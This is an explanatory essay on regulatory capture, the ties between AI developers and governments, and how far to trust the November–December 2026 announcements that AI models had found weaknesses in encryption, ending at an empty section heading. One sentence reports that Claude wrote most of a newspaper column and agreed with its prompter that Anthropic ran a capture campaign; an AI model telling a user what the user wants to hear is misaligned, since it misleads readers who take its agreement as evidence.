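# Regulatory capture, ties between AI developers and the state, and trust in safety announcements

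## Safety announcements, regulatory capture and the ties between AI developers and governments

A safety announcement is a public statement by an AI developer or a government about how dangerous or safe an AI system is, or about a danger the system has uncovered. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often make these announcements. They publish test results alongside new models, report misuse, and occasionally say they have found something dangerous but will not describe it. Governments make safety announcements too, sometimes about the same system in the same week. Outsiders can rarely check these claims because the unreleased models and most of the people who understand them are inside the companies.

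AI developers also sell to governments, give them models to test, lobby them and consult them on what to publish. So how much should a listener believe a company and the agency that oversees it when both say a system is safe, or both say it is dangerous?

A government agency's endorsement of a developer's safety announcement, meaning its public statement that the company is right, adds evidence only if the agency could have reached a different conclusion. An agency that ran its own tests and had nothing to lose by disagreeing meets this condition, while one that only repeated the company's report does not. The value of the endorsement therefore depends on the agency's independence as an evaluator (anyone who tests a developer's models or checks its claims). Independence is the degree to which an evaluator's verdict does not depend on the wishes of the party it checks.

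### Warnings and reassurances

Some of a company's announcements warn that a danger exists or is growing, and others reassure people that a danger is absent, small or under control. How much trust an announcement deserves depends on which kind it is, because the same bias makes a reassurance easier to doubt and a warning easier to believe.

When a company mainly wants to sell its model, its warnings are stronger evidence than its assurances of safety, because warnings go against its interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company announces "safe" in 95 of 100 cases where the model is safe and in 80 of 100 cases where it is not, and issues a warning in the rest. A listener who starts at even odds and hears "safe" should become only about 54 percent confident that the model is safe. A listener who starts at the same odds and hears a warning should become 80 percent confident that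 the model is dangerous, since the company warns about dangerous models four times as often as about safe ones.

The opposite holds for a company that gains from alarm. A warning can advertise how powerful its product is, build support for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or attract interest from a defence ministry. A company motivated mainly by these benefits will warn too readily, so its reassurances are its most informative statements. Real developers have reasons both to warn and to reassure, so showing that a developer has an interest is not enough to establish which way its announcement is biased. Government agencies can also be biased in either direction. An agency that has already approved a model has a reason to keep calling it safe, while one whose budget grows with the threat has a reason to find threats.

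### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. People often use the phrase for any regulator that seems too friendly to industry, but scholars have given it more exact meanings, and the differences matter when a public statement is in doubt.

The modern literature starts with *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company can lawfully have. Stigler listed four favours it might seek: a subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in support of complementary ones), and fixed prices. Barriers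 to entry avoid a drawback of cash subsidies, which attract newcomers who take a share. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line to start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's example was state limits on the size and weight of trucks. By the early 1930s American railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, and every state had such limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, and so did not compete with the railroad, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks threatened long hauls less) and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits. But road quality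 mattered to the general public too, so even in Stigler's own example the railroads and farmers were not the only influence on the limits.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", which later writers attached to it. By the time Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the field in *Regulatory Capture*, it had grown to include models of revolving doors, lobbying through information and outright pressure on regulators. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, a later article that draws its definition from Dal Bó, describes capture as a process by which regulated firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Under that definition, capture depends on the firms' influence over decisions, whether or not the public lost anything.

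Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher bar. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has three things to show:

- a stated account of what the public interest is in the case at hand, one that evidence or argument could overturn;
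- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, taken with that aim and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most allegations fail on the third point. For example, scholars have long cited an 1892 letter as evidence that the Interstate Commerce Commission was captured. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer about to become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

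Carpenter and Moss have a similar complaint about Stigler, who wanted to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone looking for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. They think even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard, falls short because there isn't enough proof of what the airlines did.

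Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or if the policy and agency were replaced entirely, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. The case studies in their volume, which range from drugs to transport, mostly found weak capture or none. A weakly captured agency's safety announcements are less trustworthy than they should be, but they are still useful evidence.

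Stigler had in mind what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain regulation that keeps rivals out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this account to AI and expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Carpenter and Moss contrast entry-barrier capture with corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, and they think most of the plausible cases of recent decades are corrosive. Entry-barrier capture should produce inflated safety warnings, because firms that want barriers need the public to believe in a danger, whereas corrosive capture should produce inflated reassurances so that firms are left alone. A listener who hears only that "the regulator is captured" therefore cannot tell whether to discount the warnings or the reassurances.

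### Information, culture and careers

Three routes to regulatory capture matter most for AI, and all of them can influence honest officials who think they are doing their jobs.

One form of regulatory capture is information capture, the term Wagner (2010) used in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* for control over a regulatory decision gained through an excess of information. American law requires an agency writing a rule to consider everything anyone submits. When the US Environmental Protection Agency drafts a rule on a toxic pollutant, a well-funded industry can send letters, telephone, hold meetings, follow up with memoranda, file formal comments, petition for reconsideration and then appeal. Overstretched staff have to deal with all of it, and public interest groups that cannot afford to keep up drop out. Wagner adds that this can happen even if nobody is trying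 to manipulate the process.

In AI, the more common worry is that an agency will depend on the developer, which knows things about its model that the agency cannot find out alone. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley has described more generally how an agency acting in good faith may rely on information from the firms it oversees and lack the means to examine it sceptically. Most writers on AI policy who speak of information capture mean something like this, and a large volume of information is only one possible cause.

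*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the volume version. The study collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI (a docket is an agency's public file on a proposed rule or a request for information) and extracted the sources that commenters cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and more law. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone look like a poor means of information capture. That conclusion seems right but narrow. The study left out reports and articles appended to the comments, which is where much of the bulk would be, and a count of citations cannot pick up the meetings and telephone calls in Wagner's account. It also doesn't address the dependence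 problem, because a company that controls access to its own model has no need to overwhelm regulators with information.

Regulators can also be captured through culture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, proposed that American financial regulators sided so often with banks in the years before 2008 because they had come to see the world as bankers did. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Kwak describes a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. An employee of the bank's regulator told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook the employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself.

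The experimental evidence for cultural capture is suggestive but indirect, because none of the participants were officials deciding a policy. People share more money with members of their own group even when the experimenters formed the groups at random. Players also made better offers to people they believed had earned "star" status in a trivia quiz, though that status was in effect random too. Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if firms had deliberately set out to produce it and the public had suffered. Still, frontier AI is a small technical field in which the people who test models and the people who build them often have the same training and the same friends, and Kwak's three mechanisms need little more than that. The shared outlook can be fearful as well as complacent,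 and evaluators who absorb the fears of a company's researchers will endorse its warnings too easily.

The third route, the revolving door, is the movement of staff between an industry and the bodies that oversee it. Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, but Kwak is more interested in how these moves affect loyalties. If such moves are normal, regulators and lobbyists "are really the same people, only at different points in their careers", and each side finds it natural to trust what the other says.

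In these last cases the dispute over intent matters less than it might seem. Someone who wants to prove that an agency is captured, or to abolish it, should have to meet something like the standard of Carpenter and Moss. Someone who only wants to know how far to believe an announcement can ask whether the agency would have said the same thing if the facts had been different. An agency that sincerely repeats what a company told it fails that test just as badly as one the company has deliberately won over.

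### Lobbying, corruption and state control

Capture is easy to run together with three other things.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence a decision, and capture is one possible result. A company that openly sends an agency its arguments and data is doing what anyone else with a stake in the matter is free to do. Sometimes the company is right, and an agency it persuades may have served the public well. Lobbying can meet the industry-action part of the three-part test, but it does not establish that the public lost out.

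Corruption is the exchange of official favours for private gain, typically against the law. It can produce capture, but Moss and Carpenter, in the conclusion to the same volume, treat the illegal purchase of regulators as the exception and implicit deals and cultural influence as more typical. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, review regulatory theory for AI policy and say much the same, pointing to gaps in expertise, revolving doors and the power to set the agenda. The absence of corruption is therefore only weak evidence that there is no capture.

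The state can also control a firm, which is the reverse of regulatory capture. Stigler also wrote of industries that the state singles out "to be used for alien purposes". A government that is a large customer, or that can invoke national security, may get a company to say things or keep quiet about them for the government's own reasons. From outside, this can look just like capture, because the company and the agency issue matching statements. But the bias to correct for is different, because under capture both say what suits the company's business, while under state control both say what suits the government, which may well prefer that they say nothing.

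### The public bodies and their ties to developers

Three public bodies come up repeatedly in disputes over AI safety announcements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models with developers' cooperation. The National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications and sets cryptographic requirements for the government's most sensitive networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests frontier models, also with developers' cooperation.

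CAISI and the UK institute are not regulators in Stigler's sense. They do not grant the licences or subsidies that might give a developer reason to capture them, but they can offer an endorsement. Their work also requires access from developers, so it inherently involves the dependence that Bagley describes.

The ties between these bodies, other parts of government and the developers are of six main kinds.

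- Governments buy from developers. In 2025 Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the US Department of Defense to develop specialised models for government use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. A contract gives the company a reason to please the agency, and it also gives the agency a reason to hope that nothing is wrong with its supplier.
- Governments test models before release. CAISI does this under voluntary agreements with developers, so an evaluator that makes itself unwelcome could lose its access.
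- Former officials advise developers. The National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council that Anthropic announced in 2025 included two former senators, Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, a former deputy director of the CIA, David S. Cohen, and a former acting secretary of defense, Patrick M. Shanahan. This is the revolving door in a mild form. The company gets people who know how the government thinks, and whom serving officials know and may well trust.
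- Companies sign voluntary accords with governments. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside audits.
- Companies lobby. They press legislators in person and agencies in writing, and business submissions are among the comments on AI dockets that Tran and colleagues studied.
- Companies consult governments on what to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in widely used encryption before they told the public, in December 2026, and they kept the methods to themselves.

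The last kind of tie is the hardest for an outsider to assess. It involves a withheld finding, a result that a developer or government says exists but whose details it does not publish. A sceptic can read the terms of a contract or an accord if somebody publishes them, and other laboratories can repeat a test once a model is on sale. Neither check is possible with a withheld finding, so the public has to rely on statements from the company and the agency, which have already talked to each other.

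## The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

In late 2026 the public heard twice that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic made the first disclosure on 30 November and published its papers, which several outside cryptographers had already read. The second came out in stages between 2 and 5 December, first from US agencies and then jointly from Anthropic and OpenAI, without technical details.

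Banks, websites and messaging apps use encryption that relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but working out which two primes produced a given answer is hard. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, depends on this. Elliptic curve cryptography, which protects bitcoin and much web traffic, depends on a different problem. As Gongora recounts in *Digital security*, the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve such problems far more efficiently.

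Nobody has built a quantum computer that large, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand one. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes the schemes efficient.

### The lattice papers, 15 to 30 November

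Anthropic had been through a smaller version of this in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. The company had sent advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June. Claude took about a week to develop the AES attack, but two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming that it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

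Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) why some results are much harder to check than others. If an attack runs in a few hours, as the one on a weaker version of HAWK did, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Checking a claimed speed-up to an attack that would take too much computation to run requires much more human attention. The November result was a speed-up of this kind.

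On 15 November, the night before a two-day cryptography workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee who had turned down an invitation posted a 283-page paper in the workshop's Slack channel, according to CNN's *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic*. The employee asked the 20 or so participants to share it only with close collaborators. They analysed it overnight. Anthropic also sent drafts to the US government.

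Rumours started within ten days. A timeline by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz begins on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI labs were almost certainly withholding cryptographic "bombshells". The next day *Nature* ran an explainer about a rumoured breakthrough, and by the weekend speculation had settled on RSA-2048, the version of RSA in common use. Aaronson wrote on the Friday that a coming breakthrough would not endanger deployed systems, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), but that reassurance spread less widely.

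On Sunday 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who claimed to have been briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title. A hash hides a text but lets anyone who guesses the text confirm the guess. Somebody had worked out the title by seven the next morning. Also on Sunday, Anthropic engineer Steve Weis linked to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), and then had to explain that the group was independent and that the link was not an announcement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that a group founded to give measured advice about cryptographic advances set off more speculation just by appearing.

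Even members of Congress were relying on the rumours. On Monday Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and federal officials, MeriTalk reported in *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A few hours later, at about six in the evening, Anthropic released four papers, and CIRG published its assessment.

### What CIRG found

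CIRG has 21 members, among them Green, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. They serve in a personal capacity, so their membership does not imply endorsement by their universities or employers. Many had attended the MIT workshop, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

The group's assessment depended on the difference between how fast the computation needed for an attack grows as keys get longer and how much computation the attack needs at the key lengths people use. Anthropic had a real advance on growth, a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems whose running time rises much more slowly than that of earlier methods. But a running time that rises slowly can still be enormous for short keys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes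 2^1000 × *n*. The new attack takes fewer steps once *n* passes about 1,010. At *n* = 200, though, the old attack takes 2^200 steps and the new one more than 2^1007, so the new attack does not make keys of that size any less secure.

CIRG found that, at the sizes in NIST's two standards, Anthropic's algorithm needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The group estimated that the number of quantum operations required would be at least 302 digits long. Three outside reviewers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits (also a 302-digit number), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

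CIRG advised organisations to continue moving to the post-quantum standards, since much smaller quantum computers would break the older systems. It also told them to choose the highest security level they could support and to combine schemes built on different mathematics. It expected researchers to improve the attack, however, as Coin Insider noted in *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

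CIRG's members had no say in Anthropic's decision to share the papers early, and some had some reason to be polite because they want more from the AI labs. One member, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, had published an article ten days earlier asking the labs to give academics their strongest models and enough computing time to test them. This matters little here, because the papers were open to everyone from Monday evening, and a cryptographer who caught CIRG in a mistake would have made a name by reporting it. Researchers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published their own analysis on Tuesday and also concluded that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists.

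One part of the reassurance did rest on Anthropic's word. CIRG reported that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, or in quantum attacks on unstructured ones. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Outsiders can check a published attack line by line, but the value of a failed search as evidence depends on the effort put into it, and they did not know how much effort Anthropic had made with its unreleased models. CIRG seems to have recognized this problem, because it urged the labs to report what they had attempted, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

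### Two government statements on 2 December

Two days later the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agency said these discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It told operators of national security systems, which handle matters such as intelligence and military command, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to the CBS News report *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA also wanted them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix at once.

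On the same day, the NSA signed a second statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use, but still called for quick upgrades.

Many readers thought the statements conflicted, but neither contained enough information to tell whether they did. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the agencies identified neither the discoveries nor the methods affected. At first it was unclear whether the NSA meant Anthropic's lattice papers. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the agency meant something else, and the Hindustan Times carried the report as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

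The statements are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. The NSA was addressing people who must keep secrets for decades, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can. A weakness that becomes usable in 2032 is already a problem for those people, though not for someone buying shoes online. The NSA signed both statements, so they don't reflect a disagreement between agencies.

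But if the statements are compatible, that is partly because they are vague. "Immediate and widespread" would leave room for a threat that is immediate but narrow, or widespread but a year away. The urgent warning also suited the NSA's existing campaign for this transition, because it came 30 days before a deadline. From 1 January, new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms, The Free Press Journal pointed out in *AI Fear*. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that the three bodies reached their reassuring assessment in consultation with technology companies, so that assessment was not independent of the finders.

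Eight companies then endorsed the government's guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, went further than any official text. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote, adding that the details would have to wait. When a user on X asked what was affected, he replied that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was.

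### The reported request to pause and the joint statement

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. According to LB.ua's summary, *Криптовалюти дешевшають після попереджень АНБ США про ризики шифрування* (2026), the agency also asked them to confine any further work to small, specialised teams working closely with it. The German outlet heise, in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, reports that the request came before the November rumours and followed a discovery separate from the lattice work. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions about the request, which is known only from press reports.

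Ollie Whitehouse, the senior technical official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid, and that it posed no immediate threat. His confirmation is weaker evidence than it sounds because the NSA had briefed his agency, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Whitehouse's staff are certainly able to spot bad mathematics, and a false endorsement would embarrass them. Still, the reports describe a close ally passing on what it had learned from the NSA, and do not mention a British team reproducing the result.

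On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a joint statement. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later.

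The labs also said that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" and had since been in "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the US government. This is an unusually plain admission that the government influenced what the statement includes and leaves out, though it does not reveal who made the final decision. The labs added that they had emphasised "the need to move responsibly and quickly", which may hint that they wanted to say more, and sooner, but the phrase is too vague to support that conclusion.

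### What an outsider could check

The table compares the two disclosures on the points a careful reader would most want to confirm.

| Question | Lattice papers (30 November) | Withheld weaknesses (2 to 5 December) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mathematics right? | Anyone with the training can read the papers. CIRG and Cloudflare's researchers assessed them. | The labs and the NSA say there are real weaknesses. The British agency, which the NSA briefed, agrees. |
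| Which systems does it concern? | ML-KEM and ML-DSA in theory, at key sizes far beyond those in use. The papers and CIRG set out the limits. | "Some" cryptography in use. Prince pointed to RSA and elliptic curves, but the labs and agencies have not said which systems their findings affect. |
| How soon could it do harm? | CIRG published a minimum cost, which others can recalculate. | Three US bodies, the British agency and the labs see no immediate threat. None has published a calculation. |
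| What did the models fail to break? | Anthropic's word, which CIRG passed on. | The labs' word that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. |
| When did the finders tell others? | Workshop participants gave CNN the date. | The labs say "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. |

The labs' refusal to give dates may be the least noticed gap in the right-hand column. The methods could help an attacker, and the dates might conceivably help too, by showing how fast such work goes. But without the dates, nobody outside the labs can tell whether "promptly" means two days or two months.

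The number of parties that agree is also weaker evidence than it appears. Two labs, three US bodies, a British agency and six other companies made compatible statements within four days, but most were repeating or supporting what the labs and the NSA had told them. The best corroboration is that two rivals each reported finding weaknesses separately, but the statement does not say that they found the same ones, and they settled its wording together.

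Outsiders can also watch what the informed parties do. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve, and the labs' early migration will take money and staff time. Companies don't usually rush such projects just to back up a claim. This is only moderate evidence, because they all had to make the move eventually, but people can check it later, since anyone who connects to a website can see what kind of key exchange it uses.

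### The fall in bitcoin

Bitcoin relies on elliptic curve signatures, so its price roughly indicates how investors reacted. It ended November at about $60,000 and was still above $59,000 on the afternoon of 2 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Why A Cybersecurity Scare Sent Bitcoin And Other Cryptocurrencies Down Sharply?* (2026). The weekend of rumours and the lattice papers therefore seem to have had little lasting effect on the price.

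After the NSA's warning, bitcoin fell almost 14 percent at one point on Thursday 3 December before recovering to about $54,300, The Korea Times reported in *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). On Friday it dropped to $48,260. On Saturday it touched $40,906, about 30 percent below Wednesday's level, then climbed back to around $44,500 after the labs' joint statement, according to the Israeli outlet ynet in *נחתך בחצי תוך חודש* (2026). Shares in Strategy, the largest corporate holder of bitcoin, fell 13 percent, and shares in the exchange Coinbase and the digital currency issuer Circle fell about 8 percent each.

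The warning was one of several causes of the fall in bitcoin's price. Investors had taken $6.2 billion out of American bitcoin funds in November, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen above 5 percent, as Mint pointed out in *AI breakthrough rattles Bitcoin* (2026). Falling prices also forced the sale of about $1.4 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money, and such sales push prices down further whatever the news is. But interest rates alone do not easily explain the timing. The second disclosure did more damage than the first, plausibly because the lattice papers gave investors a reason to dismiss the danger to bitcoin, while they could not tell from the NSA's warning how large the danger might be.

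### The argument over secrecy

After 30 November, critics focused mainly on Anthropic. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called it shameful that the company and everyone else who had kept the paper secret for weeks had "caused unnecessary panic". Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, called the result a "nothingburger". One user on X accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulation that would limit competition, according to a second ynet article, *כולם חשבו שה-AI פיצח את ההצפנה של האינטרנט. ואז הגיעה האמת*.

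Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had received a draft, had a narrower complaint. He asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to say that cryptocurrencies were safe from this result, The Block reported in *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). James Lyne, head of the cybersecurity training and research firm SANS Institute, also wished the labs had denied sooner that encryption was dead. Ciaran Martin, Britain's former cybersecurity chief, blamed both governments and the companies for letting the rumours spread and called the handling a circus, according to Omni's *Efter krypteringspaniken*.

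Kobeissi's complaint is better than Glazer's. Two weeks is not long for experts to check a 283-page paper, and publishing it unchecked could have caused a panic of its own. But Anthropic could have kept the paper private and still said that it had no bearing on RSA, which would not have helped an attacker. Kobeissi said much the same about bitcoin on the Monday, before the papers were out, and no harm came of it.

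If heise's chronology is right, the NSA and both labs already knew of the second, more serious discovery when the rumours began, which the critics could not have known. A general denial that AI had found anything wrong with deployed encryption would then have been false, and many people would have heard a true denial about the lattice paper alone as an all-clear. This is roughly what happened when Anthropic said on 30 November that "the results" had no practical consequences for today's systems. It meant the results in those papers, but plenty of readers decided that there was nothing to worry about. Mowshowitz, who defends Anthropic's decision to hold the paper while it worked out what to do, points out that those readers were proved wrong within two days.

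Other defenders appealed to ordinary security practice, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling anyone else. Will Guyatt, a broadcaster critical of AI companies, says in *Why do AI companies always make their breakthroughs our problem?* that briefing governments before the public is how responsible disclosure should work. Knodel argues that being responsible sometimes means waiting to communicate, and faults commentators for not waiting too. This defence works well for a delay with a clear end, but it is harder to apply to the December weaknesses, for which the labs have set no disclosure deadline.

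Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, drew a distinction that the labs then adopted. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports holding back findings that threaten deployed systems while defenders prepare, but opposes slowing the research that produces them. Goldwasser argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few labs, so a pause mostly gives adversaries time to catch up. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though this has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. The argument's weakness is that a frontier lab's unreleased model may be well ahead of what an adversary has. If so, a pause would do less harm than Goldwasser supposes, and a stolen result would do more.

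Three days after the NSA's warning, the labs' joint statement cited Goldwasser on the futility of slowing legitimate research. AFP, in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took this as a sign that the labs were continuing the work despite the reported request. If so, they were not simply doing what the agency wanted. But Goldwasser also credits the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent peer review, and the labs' statement says that systems earn trust "by surviving repeated attempts to break them". For the December weaknesses, the public has to take the labs' and the government's word for how those attempts went.

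## The view that warnings are a bid for rules that favour the largest developers

The X user who accused Anthropic of frightening people into regulation was repeating an argument that David Sacks had been making for more than a year. Sacks used to be the White House's AI czar and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). On a podcast that May, he had called mass unemployment and loss of control over AI legitimate worries, but said the company was hyping them well beyond the evidence.

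Sacks explains the hype with Stigler's argument that established firms want regulation that keeps rivals out. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists made the moral case for restricting alcohol sales, and bootleggers quietly profited from the restrictions. The article says that in AI the same person plays both roles.

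*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, in the partisan newsletter Malone News, cites the meat industry as a precedent. The big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it got American meat back into European markets. When Congress tightened the law in 1906, they fought mainly over who would pay the inspectors. The Treasury kept paying them, and smaller packers had to meet federal requirements that the large ones could easily afford to meet.

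Applied to AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Audits, licences and tests before release cost roughly the same whatever the size of the developer.
2. A large developer can absorb that cost and a small one can't, so such rules protect large developers from competition.
3. The developers that warn loudest are large ones, and they are the ones proposing these rules.
4. They would therefore have a reason to warn even if the danger were slight, so their warnings are weak evidence of danger.

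The columnist Erick Erickson made the fixed-cost argument in a Townhall column in September. He added that Anthropic's own model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column and had concluded that the company was running a capture campaign. A chatbot's agreement with the person prompting it is not further evidence. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks used the same argument on 30 November, when he described Anthropic's proposals as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He also expects delays, and in August he predicted that a federal testing body would become a "DMV for AI", with models queuing for approval.

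Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, shares only part of this view. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez saw a red flag in the request to loosen antitrust law so AI companies could work together on safety. But he said that the risks are real and that the public and governments should find the solutions, in consultation with industry. He objects to a few companies being in charge of the rules, which is different from thinking the rules are a trick.

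### What one fixed cost does to two developers

The figures in this table are invented. Before any new rule, both developers keep 20 percent of their revenue as profit. The audit rule costs each developer $20 million a year. In the last row, a cost that grows with sales replaces the audit cost.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Profit with no rule | $4 billion | $8 million |
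| Profit after $20 million of audits | $3.98 billion | Loss of $12 million |
| Profit after a cost of 1 percent of revenue instead | $3.8 billion | $7.6 million |

The audits would put the small developer out of business and take half a percent of the large developer's profit. That half a percent is still $20 million. To recover it at the same profit margin, the large developer would need $100 million in new sales, or all the customers of two and a half such rivals. The rule is therefore well worth its cost to the large developer if dozens of small competitors are threatening its business, but not if there are only one or two.

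Whether such rules shut out rivals depends on who the rivals are. Erickson thinks the competitor with the most to lose is Meta, whose open models (anyone can download and modify them) trailed the best closed ones by about four months. But he also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, and the cost of audits will not drive out a company that profitable. A ban on releasing powerful models for download might hurt Meta badly, but that harm would have little to do with the cost of compliance.

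### What the developers asked for

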